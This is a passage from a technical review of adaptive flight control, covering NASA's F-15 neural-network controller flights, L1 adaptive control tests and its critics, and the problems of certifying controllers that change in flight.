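| Trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll | 4 | 2 in pitch, 4 in roll |
| 2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll | 2 | 2 in pitch, 5 in roll |
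| 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll | 2 | 2 in pitch, 2 in roll |

Pilot A's flight at 2 degrees gave the best result. He said that the aircraft no longer felt sluggish and that he could not feel the coupling. The measurements were consistent with his comments. The network had raised the frequency at which the aircraft responded most strongly in pitch from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second, and had cut the unwanted roll near that frequency by about 30%. Pilot B flew with the same failure and encountered a sideways oscillation that put his rating at Level 3.

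To find out why, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the weights recorded at the end of each formation flight into a linear model, held them constant and calculated how the aircraft would respond. Only Pilot B's two bad cases showed an abnormal response in roll. Most of the abnormality came from one weight, WQ4, which fed the roll command into the pitch control. At 2 degrees it had reached 0.33. Setting it to zero in the model restored a normal roll response but also brought back much of the unwanted pitching that the weight was meant to remove.

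A better remedy would have been to move one of the roll network's own weights from −0.15 to its limit of −0.50, which would have restored the roll response with no apparent drawback. The network never made this change because the dead zone blocked the error it needed to learn from. Holding formation is mainly a pitching task, and even during the oscillation the roll errors were smaller than those of an intact aircraft in moderately aggressive flying. The dead zone worked as intended, but the engineers had chosen its size for a different aircraft and task.

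In the gun-sight task, the oscillation was in pitch. With the stabilator locked at trim, the network improved Pilot A's rating for bringing the sight onto the target from 5 to 3, but his oscillation rating worsened from 2 to 3. Pilot B's oscillation rating in pitch worsened from 2 to 5. With the stabilator 2 degrees from trim, his precise-tracking ratings worsened from 2.5 in pitch and 3 in roll to 6 in both. He said he did not feel the tendency to oscillate when he flew less aggressively.

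### Two learners on one stick

The pilots also learned to fly with the failure. The first time Pilot A flew formation with the stabilator locked at trim, he rated the precise tracking 5 and described a "real huge" tendency to oscillate. When he flew it again on a later date, still without the network, his rating improved to 3.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilot was now moving the stick diagonally without being aware of it, which cancelled much of the roll. This left the network less to improve and probably made its task harder. If the pilot always combines pitch and roll movements in the same proportion, the data cannot show which caused an error, just as data from the steady pull-up described earlier cannot separate two gains.

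The network's weights depended on how each pilot had flown, so two pilots flying with the same jammed tail could end up with different controllers. Each pilot then had to adjust to a controller that was adjusting to him. Pilot A noticed that the aircraft improved significantly after about 30 seconds of formation flying, and the recorded weights changed at the same time. Pilot B said his rating of one task changed as he flew it.

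Bomben and colleagues suggest bringing in guest pilots who have not practised on smaller failures, since the crew of a damaged aircraft would have had no practice either. They also suspect that preventing oscillation matters more for a safe recovery than removing the coupling, because the pilots compensated for the coupling so well. If so, the network was adding oscillation, which pilots handled badly, while removing a problem they could handle.

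### Flights with a destabilised aircraft

The network did better when the failure affected stability but kept the aircraft symmetric. To simulate this failure, the engineers multiplied the normal canard movement by a chosen number. A multiplier of 1 left the aircraft unchanged, and negative values moved the canards in the opposite direction to normal.

With a multiplier of −0.5, Pilot A's rating for precise tracking in formation went from 2 on the intact aircraft to 3 with the failure, and back to 2 with the network on. His oscillation rating went from 1 to 4 and back to 1. Pilot B's tracking rating went from 1.5 to 4, then improved to 2. But in the 3 g turn, Pilot B found that the network helped slightly in pitch and made the sideways motion worse.

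These improvements were small because the failure was mild. In flight, the wrong canard movement upset the aircraft less than the simulator had predicted, so NASA prepared software with larger negative multipliers. Bosworth reports the resulting stability margins. To calculate them, he combined a mathematical model of the controller with the response measured as pilots moved the stick back and forth at steadily rising frequencies. An unstable aircraft needs a minimum gain to hold it steady, so the gain margin here is how much gain the loop could lose before falling below that minimum.

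| Canard multiplier | Loss of gain tolerated, network off | Loss of gain tolerated, network on | Phase margin, network off | Phase margin, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | not yet flown | 12° | not yet flown |

At −1.5, the network more than doubled both margins, the strongest evidence from the project that adaptation can make a failing aircraft safer. However, the real weights had not settled, while each figure is for a controller with constant weights. Bosworth set these to their average during the test, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary.

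When the pilot repeated the frequency test at −1.5 without resetting the network, the weights kept moving and one of them reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but the rising gain reduced the margin against too much gain, and a resonance began to appear at about 15 radians per second. As in the Rohrs example, the margin shrank as tracking improved because the adaptive law doesn't measure it. Bosworth notes that the network would respond to a lost margin only once the aircraft began to oscillate. He proposes feeding a measurement of the margin into the adaptation, or lowering the performance the reference model specifies when the aircraft can no longer achieve it.

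### Where flight and simulation differed

The simulator predicted the wrong severity for the canard failure, but when Larson and colleagues fed it the recorded stick movements from a later flight, the simulated motion closely matched the aircraft's. The network's yaw signal matched less well, but that signal was very small.

The pilots' ratings were harder to predict. Bomben and colleagues applied several standard handling-quality formulas to the aircraft with its stabilator locked at trim and the network off. From the flight data, one formula predicted an average Cooper-Harper rating of 8.4, but the pilots rated the failure between 3 and 6. Another method correctly predicted a tendency to oscillate. The formulas describe how the aircraft responds to the stick and don't account for a pilot gradually learning to push it diagonally.

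Some of the problems feared in the 1980s did not occur. Sensor noise and turbulence did not disrupt the learning, and the network did not worsen the handling when there was no failure. The floating limiter disengaged the system only a few times, during aggressive flying. But the tests were short and closely watched, and they could not have revealed a drift that takes hours to develop.

### Gen2a

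NASA called the revised version Gen2a. Burken and colleagues traced much of the earlier trouble to the network's inputs, one of which contained U_dd, the output of the conventional feedback. The learning signal Z came from the same tracking error as U_dd, so the two usually had the same sign. Their product therefore pushed the weight in one direction almost regardless of what was wrong with the aircraft. In the Rohrs example, the square of a ripple had driven a gain upwards in the same way.

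Delay made this worse. Signals took four or five computing cycles, or about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, to pass between the network's computer and the flight computers, so some tracking error was unavoidable whenever the pilot moved the stick quickly. The network increased its gain in response to this error, and the extra gain could cause an oscillation, which produced more error and still more gain.

The engineers made five changes:

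- They removed U_dd from the inputs and used signals from the reference model and the sensors.
- They replaced the separate dead zone on each input with a single one for each axis. In roll, the earlier arrangement had blocked almost all the data for one weight while letting nearly everything through for another.
- They based the yaw adaptation on sideslip, the angle at which the aircraft moves sideways through the air.
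- They slowed the learning during large manoeuvres by normalising it, as described in the previous section.
- They made every weight decay slightly at each step unless the error kept renewing it.

To compare the versions, the pilots banked the aircraft from one side to the other with the left stabilator locked at trim. Without adaptation, the roll rate differed from the reference model by up to 14 degrees per second. The original network did no better, while Gen2a halved the error to 7. For precise tracking in formation, the average rating was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the original network and 3 with Gen2a.

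Gen2a therefore succeeded where the original network had failed, and on these averages it moved the aircraft from Level 2 to Level 1. But there were few ratings, and Burken and colleagues say a definitive verdict on the original network would need more. Pilots also cannot repeat a manoeuvre exactly. The flights tested all five changes together, so the comparison does not show which of them mattered. The engineers had also designed the changes after studying this failure, so the result is weaker evidence about how Gen2a would handle damage that nobody has foreseen.

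### Simpler controllers on an F/A-18

Around 2010 NASA continued the work on an F/A-18 fighter. Bosworth had named it as the next test aircraft, with four research computers and the production control system as a backup. The engineers now wanted to find out how complex an adaptive controller had to be to restore acceptable handling.

The researchers kept a dynamic inversion controller and added three versions of model reference adaptive control to it, one at a time. The simplest adjusted one parameter in pitch and one in roll with a basic gradient law. The next adjusted the same two parameters with a normalised law that included Nguyen's optimal control modification, and the most complex added another parameter in each axis. Two pilots flew all three versions and the non-adaptive controller with simulated failures that destabilised the aircraft or coupled its axes. Some tasks required very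 precise flying, to reveal any conflict between the pilot and the adaptation.

The smaller number of parameters makes such a controller much easier to check. The original F-15 network had 23 inputs across its three axes, and each input had its own weight. Testing every combination of ten values per weight would take 10²³ simulations, compared with 100 for the simplest F/A-18 controller.

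## L1 adaptive control, its flight tests and its critics, from 2005

NASA's F-15 team had slowed the network's learning and trimmed its inputs to stop it from oscillating. Naira Hovakimyan, now at the University of Illinois, and Chengyu Cao developed L1 adaptive control to keep adaptation fast while stopping oscillation from reaching the control surfaces. In Ball's *Adaptive flight control testing benefits TPS, university students*, an Air Force news article, Hovakimyan dates the method's development to 2004–2008 and says the 1997 flights of the X-36, an experimental aircraft, had shown the need for it.

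Fast adaptation tends to put high frequencies into the control signal and make the loop more sensitive to delay. *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues, 2011) describes how the US Air Force and Boeing dealt with this in flight tests in the late 1990s. Engineers ran many randomised simulations to find the best speed of adaptation for each flight condition, which meant the adaptive controller now had a gain schedule, although it was supposed to make gain schedules unnecessary.

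### Predictor, fast law and filter

Hovakimyan and colleagues explain the method on an aircraft with one measured quantity. With numbers put in, the aircraft might obey

dx/dt = −3x + u + θ·x

where x is the pitch rate, u is the pitch acceleration that the controller commands through the elevator, and θ is an unknown constant between −5 and 5. With θ at 0 the aircraft responds as the designer wants, closing most of any gap in a third of a second. With θ at 5 it is unstable, and any pitch rate grows by itself. A controller that knew θ could cancel the unwanted term by setting u to 3r − θx, where r is the pilot's command.

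The L1 controller estimates θ in three steps. The first is a state predictor, a running simulation of the aircraft that uses the current estimate θ̂ in place of θ:

dx̂/dt = −3x̂ + u + θ̂·x

The second is an adaptive law that changes the estimate whenever the predicted pitch rate x̂ differs from the measured one:

dθ̂/dt = −γ · x · (x̂ − x)

Projection, the boundary rule described earlier, keeps θ̂ between −5 and 5. Up to this point the scheme is equivalent to ordinary model reference adaptive control. The third step, a low-pass filter on the control signal, is what makes it L1:

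du/dt = c · (3r − θ̂·x − u)

The filter passes slow changes and suppresses fast ones. Its bandwidth c, in radians per second, is roughly the frequency at which suppression begins.

If γ is 10,000 and the aircraft is pitching at a steady 1 degree per second, the estimate can oscillate about 16 times a second. Without the filter, this oscillation would reach the elevator at full size, but a filter with a bandwidth of 6 radians per second cuts it to about a seventeenth.

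A filter also adds lag, and extra lag destabilised the adaptive loop in the Rohrs example. But this filter adds no lag to the estimation, because the predictor receives the same filtered command as the aircraft, and the command cancels out when the aircraft's equation is subtracted from the predictor's. An actuator's lag does not cancel, because the predictor's equation leaves it out.

### The bounds and the norm condition

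A Lyapunov argument like the one in the A-4D example shows that, if the predictor starts at the measured pitch rate,

|x̂ − x| ≤ 2θ_max/√γ

at every moment, where θ_max is the largest possible size of θ, here 5. With γ at 10,000 the prediction is never wrong by more than 0.1 degrees per second. The theorems of 1980 promised only that the error would eventually vanish, so this is a much more useful kind of guarantee.

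But an accurate prediction does not make the aircraft safe, because x and x̂ could both grow without limit while staying close together. Monopoli's augmented error had left the same gap. In L1 control, the designer closes it by choosing a filter that satisfies a condition on a quantity called the L1 norm, from which the method takes its name. The L1 norm of a system is the largest output it can produce from an input that never exceeds 1 in either direction. To calculate it, an engineer takes the system's response to a brief impulse and adds up its absolute size over all time. In this example the condition is

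‖(1 − C(s)) / (s + 3)‖ · θ_max < 1

where C(s) is the filter and the bars stand for the L1 norm. The factor 1 − C(s) is the part of the unknown term that the filter prevents the controller from cancelling. This remainder disturbs the pitch rate, which in turn produces more of the unknown term. If the product is below 1, the effect shrinks on each trip round the loop and everything stays bounded.

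When the condition holds, the aircraft's motion and the control signal both stay close to those of an ideal reference system, within a distance proportional to 1/√γ. The reference system uses a non-adaptive controller that is given the exact uncertainty but must still act through the filter. It differs from the reference model, which is the response the designer wants. Faster adaptation brings the aircraft closer to the reference system, but the remaining gap between that system and the reference model can be narrowed only by using a filter with a higher bandwidth.

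The table shows how widening the filter reduces the time-delay margin, which is the extra delay the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. The values apply when adaptation is fast enough for the aircraft to behave like the reference system.

| Filter bandwidth c (rad/s) | Norm condition (must be below 1) | Overshoot after a step command, θ = 5 | Time-delay margin, θ = 0 (s) | Time-delay margin, θ = 5 (s) |
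|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.23 | 59% | 0.524 | 0.095 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 19% | 0.262 | 0.130 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 1% | 0.131 | 0.096 |
| 24 | 0.31 | none | 0.065 | 0.057 |

Raising the filter bandwidth from 6 to 24 removes the overshoot but cuts the unstable aircraft's delay margin by more than half. A very narrow filter is no safer, because an unstable aircraft needs prompt correction. At a bandwidth of 3, the norm condition fails even though the loop is still stable. The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so it can rule out designs that would work.

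### The Rohrs example on a small aircraft

Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues (2011), in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, reproduced the Rohrs example in flight. Their co-author Lena Valavani had helped write the original. They used a small unmanned aircraft with a commercial autopilot and added an adaptive loop that adjusted the turn rate commanded to the autopilot. Software passed the measured turn rate through an extra lag that the adaptive loop's designers had not allowed for. With this lag, the measured response to a command oscillating at 1.6 radians per second, about once every four seconds, was half a cycle late.

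The team compared an ordinary model reference adaptive controller, the same controller with the e-modification leak, and an L1 controller. They tuned the ordinary and L1 controllers to have similar performance on slow commands and similar time-delay margins, about 0.15 seconds in simulation. The L1 controller had an adaptation gain of 30,000 and a filter bandwidth of 0.6 radians per second.

In flight, when the command included an oscillation at the critical frequency, the ordinary controller's parameters drifted until it was commanding turn rates above 100 degrees per second. Limits inside the autopilot protected the aircraft. With e-modification the parameters stayed bounded, but the aircraft did not follow even the constant part of the command. The L1 controller remained stable and followed the constant part, but not the oscillation, which was well above the filter's bandwidth. In another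 run the team let the ordinary controller go unstable and then switched to L1, which restored stability in about 1.5 seconds.

In turbulence, the L1 controller's estimate hit its projection limits, and the control signal oscillated about once a second for about three seconds. Dobrokhodov and colleagues say they had set the limits too tight. They also report that they checked the norm condition for the aircraft and autopilot without the extra lag, so the flights tested the controller outside the conditions for which they had verified its guarantee.

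The team concludes that L1 control solves the problem that Rohrs and colleagues posed. The flights show that it avoids this particular instability, but the aircraft would have been stable with no adaptive loop at all, because the extra lag lay outside the autopilot's own loop. The team also did not fly a well-tuned fixed controller in place of the adaptive loop. The closest comparison was a simulation with one aileron jammed at 6 degrees. The L1 controller recovered in 15 seconds, while the ordinary adaptive controller and the autopilot alone each took about 20.

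### NASA's subscale airliner

NASA then tried the method in its AirSTAR project, where a test pilot in a ground station flew a 5.5% scale model of a twin-engined airliner. The model had a wingspan of 6.5 feet and weighed 54 pounds. Gregory, Xargay and colleagues report flights from September 2010 and May 2011 in *Flight Test of L1 Adaptive Control Law*.

In the hardest handling test, the pilot began 100 feet above a simulated runway and 90 feet to one side, and had to line up and touch down inside a marked box. To imitate damage, the computers moved some control surfaces in ways that cancelled the aircraft's natural stability in pitch and its damping in roll. In the damaged cases the pilot also had only half the normal pitch control. The table gives the pilot's Cooper-Harper ratings, where lower is better.

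| Aircraft | Stick connected directly to the surfaces | L1 controller |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4 | 3 |
| Stability cancelled (100% reduction) | 10 | 5 |
| Unstable (125% reduction) | not reported | 7 |

L1 improved the rating from 10, where a crash is expected, to 5, where landing takes considerable effort. But the 10 was for the aircraft with no feedback control at all, and almost any competent controller would have improved on that. Gregory and colleagues say that L1's ratings were among the best of all the controllers the project tested, but they don't give the others' ratings.

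It is also unclear how much the adaptive part contributed. Gregory and colleagues say that the controller had no non-adaptive baseline. On its *AirSTAR* page, Hovakimyan's own laboratory, the Advanced Controls Research Lab, calls the system that followed the pilot's commands "all-adaptive" but lists alongside it a non-adaptive stability augmentation system in pitch and in roll, the axis in which the pilot had to work hardest.

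The stall flights were more impressive. Wind-tunnel data predicted that the model would go out of control at an angle of attack of 24 degrees. The L1 controller slowly raised the angle to about 25 degrees, with the elevator at the end of its travel, before the model went out of control and then recovered. NASA's researchers used the controller to hold the model near the stall while they collected aerodynamic data, for longer than they could with the stick connected directly to the control surfaces.

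These flights also showed the filter trade-off. The engineers widened one filter to track angle of attack more precisely near the stall, and the total delay the system could tolerate fell from 146 to 116 milliseconds. Gregory and colleagues say the theory predicts this loss. The model's normal delay was 21 milliseconds, so a large margin remained.

### The Learjet and the F-16

In 2015 the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew an L1 controller on a piloted Learjet owned by Calspan. The jet has a computer that can make it handle like a different or damaged aircraft. According to the Advanced Controls Research Lab's *Learjet*, F-16 and B-52 pilots tested 16 altered configurations, each at several levels of severity. The changes included weaker controls, a shifted centre of gravity and coupling between the axes. The team also examined gain and time-delay margins.

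The L1 controller received no information about which configuration was active. Cotting, Jeffrey and colleagues report in *Can I get L1 on?* that it largely restored normal Learjet handling and kept it consistent across configurations, including some prone to harmful interaction with the pilot. The pilots also made straight-in landings in two configurations. The title comes from a flight in which, according to the Advanced Controls Research Lab, the aircraft was swinging widely in roll and yaw and the pilot asked for the L1 controller so he could do his task.

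Sixteen configurations are a much broader test than the F-15's two kinds of failure. The test school led the work and had not invented the method, although Hovakimyan and members of her group were co-authors. As on the F-15, the damage existed only in software.

The F-16 tests followed in 2016 on VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. University of Illinois MechSE's *Hovakimyan's groundbreaking L1 testing on F-16 underway* describes ten two-hour flights with simulated failures to evaluate L1 as a backup controller. Ball, in *VISTA gives TPS clearer view of new flight control system*, reports that the test pilot school completed the tests as a group project for five students, three of them pilots. One aim was to see whether L1 could make normally unsafe configurations fly acceptably. A safety pilot could take over if the aircraft went outside set limits.

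Ball writes in the second article that the project helped to validate the controller, but neither article reports a handling rating, a stability margin or any problems. The laboratory's overview, *Applications in Flight Control*, still describes the F-16 work as a plan. The project therefore shows that a test school was willing to fly the controller on a fighter, but adds little to the Learjet evidence about how well it works.

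### The critics' algebra

During these flights, control theorists disputed whether L1 control was adaptive in any useful sense. Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, argue that L1 control is essentially the same as a PI controller, the standard controller in industry, which has fixed gains. A PI controller adds two corrections, one proportional to the present error and the other to the error's accumulated total.

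The one-state example is enough to test this. The filter equation contains the sum θ̂·x + u, and so does the predictor equation, where it equals dx̂/dt + 3x̂. Substituting one into the other gives

du/dt = c · (3r − 3x̂ − dx̂/dt)

and integrating from rest gives

u = 3c · ∫(r − x̂) dt − c · x̂

The estimate θ̂ no longer appears, leaving a PI controller with constant gains that acts on the predicted pitch rate instead of the measured one. This is exact for any γ. Adaptation affects the control signal only by keeping x̂ close to x, and the closer they are, the more the L1 controller resembles a PI controller connected directly to the gyroscope. By the bound above, the predicted and measured rates differ by at most 0.1 degrees per second when γ is 10,000.

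The same substitution works for the controller that Dobrokhodov and colleagues flew. Its filter bandwidth was 0.6 and its reference model had a bandwidth of 1.5, so the turn rate it commanded was

u = r + 0.6 · ∫(r − ŷ) dt − 0.4 · ŷ

where ŷ is the predicted turn rate. Its adaptive law was simpler than the one in the example, because it estimated all the uncertainty as a single unknown signal and did not multiply the prediction error by anything. The law therefore lacked the sequence of operations to which Rohrs and colleagues had traced their instability. As long as the estimate stayed within its limits, the whole controller was linear with constant coefficients, and it could not have failed in the way that the test was designed to reveal.

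Replacing ŷ with the measured turn rate gives an ordinary PI controller. In the team's own model of the aircraft and autopilot, with the extra lag included, this controller is stable and has a gain margin of about 2.3. Without the extra lag, the model overstates the time-delay margin, giving about 2 seconds when the team found 0.15 seconds in simulation with the real autopilot. The model still suggests that a fixed controller with two modest gains could have passed the same test.

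L1's supporters have answered some of the criticism. *Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018), which applies L1 control to electrical networks, says that one critical paper wrongly placed the filter only at the input to the reference model. This doesn't affect the algebra above, which applies the filter to the control signal, as Hovakimyan and colleagues intended. The same work acknowledges that very large adaptation gains make the equations hard for a computer to solve, and that the solver can fail or produce spurious high frequencies. On the small unmanned aircraft, a gain of 30,000 gives the estimator a natural oscillation with a period of about 0.03 seconds, or three steps of the aircraft's 100-hertz computer.

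The main result of the developers' theory is that the L1 controller stays close to a non-adaptive reference system. This does not really contradict the critics, and Ortega and Panteley cite a paper that Hovakimyan co-wrote on the limiting behaviour of L1 controllers. The two sides disagree mostly about how valuable the result is.

### A defect or the reason for confidence

A controller that provably stays close to a fixed one is easier to approve, because engineers can calculate meaningful stability margins before take-off. Jacklin's objection about margins therefore does not apply to it. *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues, 2010), the conference version of the Rohrs flight paper, emphasises that an L1 controller's time-delay margin stays above a calculable minimum however fast the controller adapts. Nguyen's optimal control modification has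 computable margins for the same reason.

An engineer could get the same margins by building the PI controller directly, without a predictor, projection limits or a fast estimator, and would have less software to check. The projection limits were one of the few nonlinear parts of the flown L1 controller, and reaching them caused the oscillation in turbulence.

L1 control also gives up the improvement from one manoeuvre to the next that adaptation was supposed to provide. In the A-4D example, the damaged aircraft responded a little faster after each command. A PI controller removes the steady error in every manoeuvre but carries nothing over to the next. A PI controller also has the usual weakness of a fixed gain. If the elevator in the one-state example became nine times as powerful, which is the range in the A-4D figures, the time-delay margin with a filter bandwidth of 6 would fall from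 0.26 seconds to 0.03. AirSTAR is some evidence that this weakness matters less in practice than it might. According to Hovakimyan's laboratory, the model used a single set of adaptive-controller settings throughout its flight envelope, and its permitted speeds, from 40 to 100 knots, correspond to a sixfold range of dynamic pressure.

Hovakimyan and colleagues say that L1 control works "without resorting to high-gain feedback". That is true of the small unmanned aircraft, whose equivalent gains were 0.4 and 0.6. But in the one-state example, the proportional gain equals the filter bandwidth, so a designer who widens the filter to handle a badly damaged aircraft also raises the feedback gain.

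Pilots did land a badly destabilised model and fly a Learjet that had been altered in 16 ways, and the controller did not need information about what was wrong. But given the algebra, these results are evidence for a well-chosen feedback loop with a calculable margin, and much weaker evidence about whether engineers can assure a controller whose behaviour depends on what it has learned. A direct test would be to fly the equivalent PI controller through the Learjet's 16 configurations, with pilots who did not know which controller was engaged.

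## What certification demands of a controller that changes in flight

A calculable stability margin would help an adaptive controller get approved, but it is only part of the evidence certification authorities expect. Most of the other evidence concerns whether engineers specified in writing what the controller should do and showed that the software does it.

### Approval of a fixed control law

Authorities approve a design first, and then each aircraft built to it. Type certification means that the design complies with standards meant to demonstrate adequate safety, and every product must then conform to the certified design (Cofer, 2012, *Formal Methods and DO-178C*).

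The American airworthiness regulations require an aircraft to behave in ways that a test pilot can observe. On a large aircraft, for example, quick pitching oscillations must be heavily damped, and the pilot must be able to control sideways oscillations without exceptional skill. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a report that the FAA sponsored but did not adopt as policy, points out that the regulations do not discuss stability in terms of gain and phase margins. Engineers calculate these margins at many combinations of speed, altitude and weight because flight tests can sample only a few of them.

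Engineers also list how each function could fail and classify each failure by its effect on the aircraft. For a failure that could destroy the aircraft, the usual limit is one occurrence per billion flight hours. Jacklin notes that a single system can meet this limit alone, or several redundant systems can meet it together.

Failure rates suit parts that wear out, but not software, where a programming mistake is either present or absent. Engineers therefore assign software a level from A to E according to the worst failure it could contribute to, and the level determines how much evidence they must produce. DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in December 2011, is the standard for that evidence.

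Under DO-178C, engineers break the aircraft's requirements down into software requirements, then refine those until they are detailed enough to code from. They trace each requirement to its code and each piece of code back to a requirement, to catch anything missing or unintended. They then test the software and measure how much of the code the tests exercised. The Boeing 777X's flight control system is at level A, according to Rapita Systems, which supplies tools for this work. Level A requires the strictest measure of coverage. If a decision in the code depends on three conditions, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

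### Requirements and tests

Jacklin reviewed 25 items that DO-178B calls for and judged that adaptation makes six of them harder: the performance requirements, the software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the overall certification plan and the development records. He notes that some developers see no special obstacle, because engineers can write requirements and a test plan for an adaptive controller as they can for any other. He replies that DO-178B does not specify how good the plan has to be. The FAA and its designated representatives decide that, and they had no approved adaptive controller to use as a precedent.

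For a fixed controller, an engineer can require the nose to reach 3.2 degrees per second within 0.15 seconds of a command for 5 degrees per second. For an adaptive controller on a damaged aircraft, the requirement must also specify how much damage to allow for, how badly the aircraft may respond while the gain is changing, and for how long. In the earlier A-4D example, the tracking error fell to zero, but the gain stopped at 0.59 instead of 0.93. That controller would meet a requirement on the final error but fail one on the gain, and it might also fail one on how quickly the aircraft responds to the next command.

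The software's role also affects what engineers have to show. Jacklin asks whether an adaptive controller should always be active or only run when the pilot switches it on, which might put it in a less demanding safety category. He cites a Garmin autopilot on Cirrus light aircraft with a wing-leveling button that can recover the aircraft from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch. Regulators approved it as part of the autopilot, a tool for the pilot, rather than as an automatic adaptive controller.

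A test needs an expected result, and Wilkinson and colleagues say this is hard to establish when the gains depend on the flight so far. But they note that the controller they studied is deterministic once all its starting conditions, including the learned values, are fixed. An engineer can therefore repeat a laboratory test exactly by loading the same gains, but cannot know which gains the aircraft will have in service.

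This also makes it harder to say whether an aircraft conforms to its certified design. Two new aircraft may have identical gains when they leave the factory and different ones a month later. Engineers could reset the gains before every flight, which would erase what the controller had learned. Or they could define the certified design as the adaptive law and a permitted range of gains, but then they would have to show that the whole range is safe.

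Adaptation also complicates the use of redundant computers. DO-178B encourages engineers to protect a critical function by calculating it in two different ways and comparing the answers. Jacklin points out that two adaptive controllers could reach the same final result by different routes, so a disagreement before then would not necessarily mean that either had failed.

### Full coverage of almost nothing

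Structural coverage, the measure of how much code the tests exercise, shows the mismatch best. The A-4D's adaptive law was

dk/dt = −γ · e · (r − q)

An engineer could program this in about one line of code containing no decisions. A single test run would execute that line and achieve full structural coverage, even if the gain stayed at 0.5 throughout and the run tested hardly any of the controller's possible behaviour.

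A fixed controller also faces infinitely many airspeeds, but engineers can divide them into ranges and test representative values from each. Wilkinson and colleagues want to group learned values in the same way, so that one test can stand for many, and to measure how much of the learned range the tests have covered. They say that no technique exists for either. Without such techniques, engineers also find it harder to show that the software has no unintended behaviour, or to establish the longest time its calculations could take. Some parts of certification, such as following coding standards, are probably no harder than usual.

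### Time-delay margin

Gain and phase margins are defined for linear loops with constant gains. Time-delay margin has a meaning for any loop, because an engineer can measure it by adding delay, in simulation or in the real hardware. For a linear loop the calculation is

time-delay margin = phase margin / crossover frequency

with the phase margin in radians and the crossover frequency in radians per second. The crossover frequency is the one at which a ripple returns from a trip round the loop at its original size. A phase margin of 60 degrees is 1.05 radians, so a loop that crosses over at 3 radians per second tolerates an extra delay of 0.35 seconds, while one that crosses over at 15 tolerates only 0.07. The same phase margin gives much less protection against delay in the faster loop.

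In the A-4D example at sea level and Mach 0.4, a gain of 0.5 gives a phase margin of 51 degrees and a crossover frequency of 6.85 radians per second, which together give the time-delay margin of 0.13 seconds mentioned earlier. If adaptation raises the gain to 0.7 in the same flight condition, the time-delay margin falls to 0.064 seconds. It falls to 0.023 seconds at a gain of 0.93 and to zero at about 1.15. The 0.13 seconds an engineer measured before take-off would therefore apply only to the starting gain.

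These figures also treat the gain as constant while the delay is added. In a real adaptive controller, the delay changes the error, and the error changes the gain. A made-up example isolates this effect. Suppose an aircraft's pitch rate x obeys

dx/dt = −3x + k · r

where r is a steady command and k is an adjustable multiplier. The law is dk/dt = −γ · r · e, where e is the difference between x and the reference model's output. There is no feedback in this loop except through the adaptation. With r constant, the whole system happens to be linear, so its time-delay margin can be calculated exactly. The table uses a γ of 10.

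| Steady command r | Time-delay margin (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.078 |
| 5 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.003 |

The value of k makes no difference here. The margin shrinks because the adaptation loop's gain grows with the square of the command, as it did under the MIT rule. A controller that tolerated a third of a second of delay in gentle flying would be unstable with a hundredth of a second in a hard manoeuvre. Normalising the law would remove much of this variation, but a time-delay margin would still apply only to a particular aircraft, set of gains and manoeuvre.

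L1 control avoids much of the problem by staying close to a fixed controller. In *L1 Adaptive Flight Control System*, Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues set the filters for NASA's subscale airliner to give a time-delay margin of at least 0.1 seconds and a gain margin of 6 decibels (a factor of two).

### Simulation in bulk

Jacklin expects simulation to be central to any approval. DO-178B already allowed credit for high-fidelity simulation, and deliberately damaging a wing in flight to test a controller would be dangerous. The usual method is to vary the aircraft's characteristics and the flight conditions over many runs.

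If engineers try every combination, three parameters with five values each require 125 runs, and ten parameters require nearly ten million. Choosing combinations at random avoids this growth but is likely to miss rare failures. If one combination in 10,000 is unstable, 1,000 random runs have about a 90% chance of missing them all.

Aviation's usual failure rates are also hard to demonstrate by sampling. If each simulated run represents one flight hour, engineers would need about three billion runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a billion fails. At one run per second, this would take 95 years. A large enough group of computers could do it sooner, but the result would apply to the aircraft only if the simulator reproduced the rare conditions accurately. NASA's F-15 simulator predicted the wrong severity even for a failure that the engineers had designed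 themselves.

Engineers can also search for failures deliberately. Jacklin describes RASCLE, a tool used at NASA's Langley Research Center that calculates which change in conditions reduces stability fastest and moves the next simulation in that direction. This should find an instability in far fewer runs than random sampling. But if the search finds nothing, engineers still don't know the failure rate, and the search may have missed an unstable region in another direction.

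### What a stability proof adds

A Lyapunov proof can cover infinitely many gains at once, which no number of test runs can do. In the A-4D example, the function V starts at 13.4 and never increases. Because V includes the squared tracking error, the aircraft's pitch rate can never differ from the model's by more than 3.7 degrees per second. In the calculated response, the difference was about 1 degree per second. The same argument shows that the gain stays between 0.50 and 1.35. An engineer could write these limits into a requirement before flight.

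The stability proofs hold for an aircraft with no delay, no disturbance and a constant elevator effect. Jacklin objects that such proofs depend on a mathematical description of the aircraft and cannot establish stability if damage changes the aircraft. His objection is too strong for the A-4D proof, which works for any positive elevator effect, even if the engineer doesn't know its value. But it does apply if the damage adds a lag, couples the axes or keeps getting worse while the controller adapts.

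He also objects that a Lyapunov proof does not guarantee how quickly the controller learns. For the subscale airliner, Xargay and colleagues considered the first two or three seconds after a failure the key to safe flight, because if the controller learned too slowly, the aircraft could leave the conditions for which anyone had an accurate model.

Jacklin's third concern is that few engineers understand Lyapunov proofs easily, so a certification official may give them little weight. He thinks it highly possible that Lyapunov analysis will never provide the assurance certification needs.

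### Limits on the gains, and monitors

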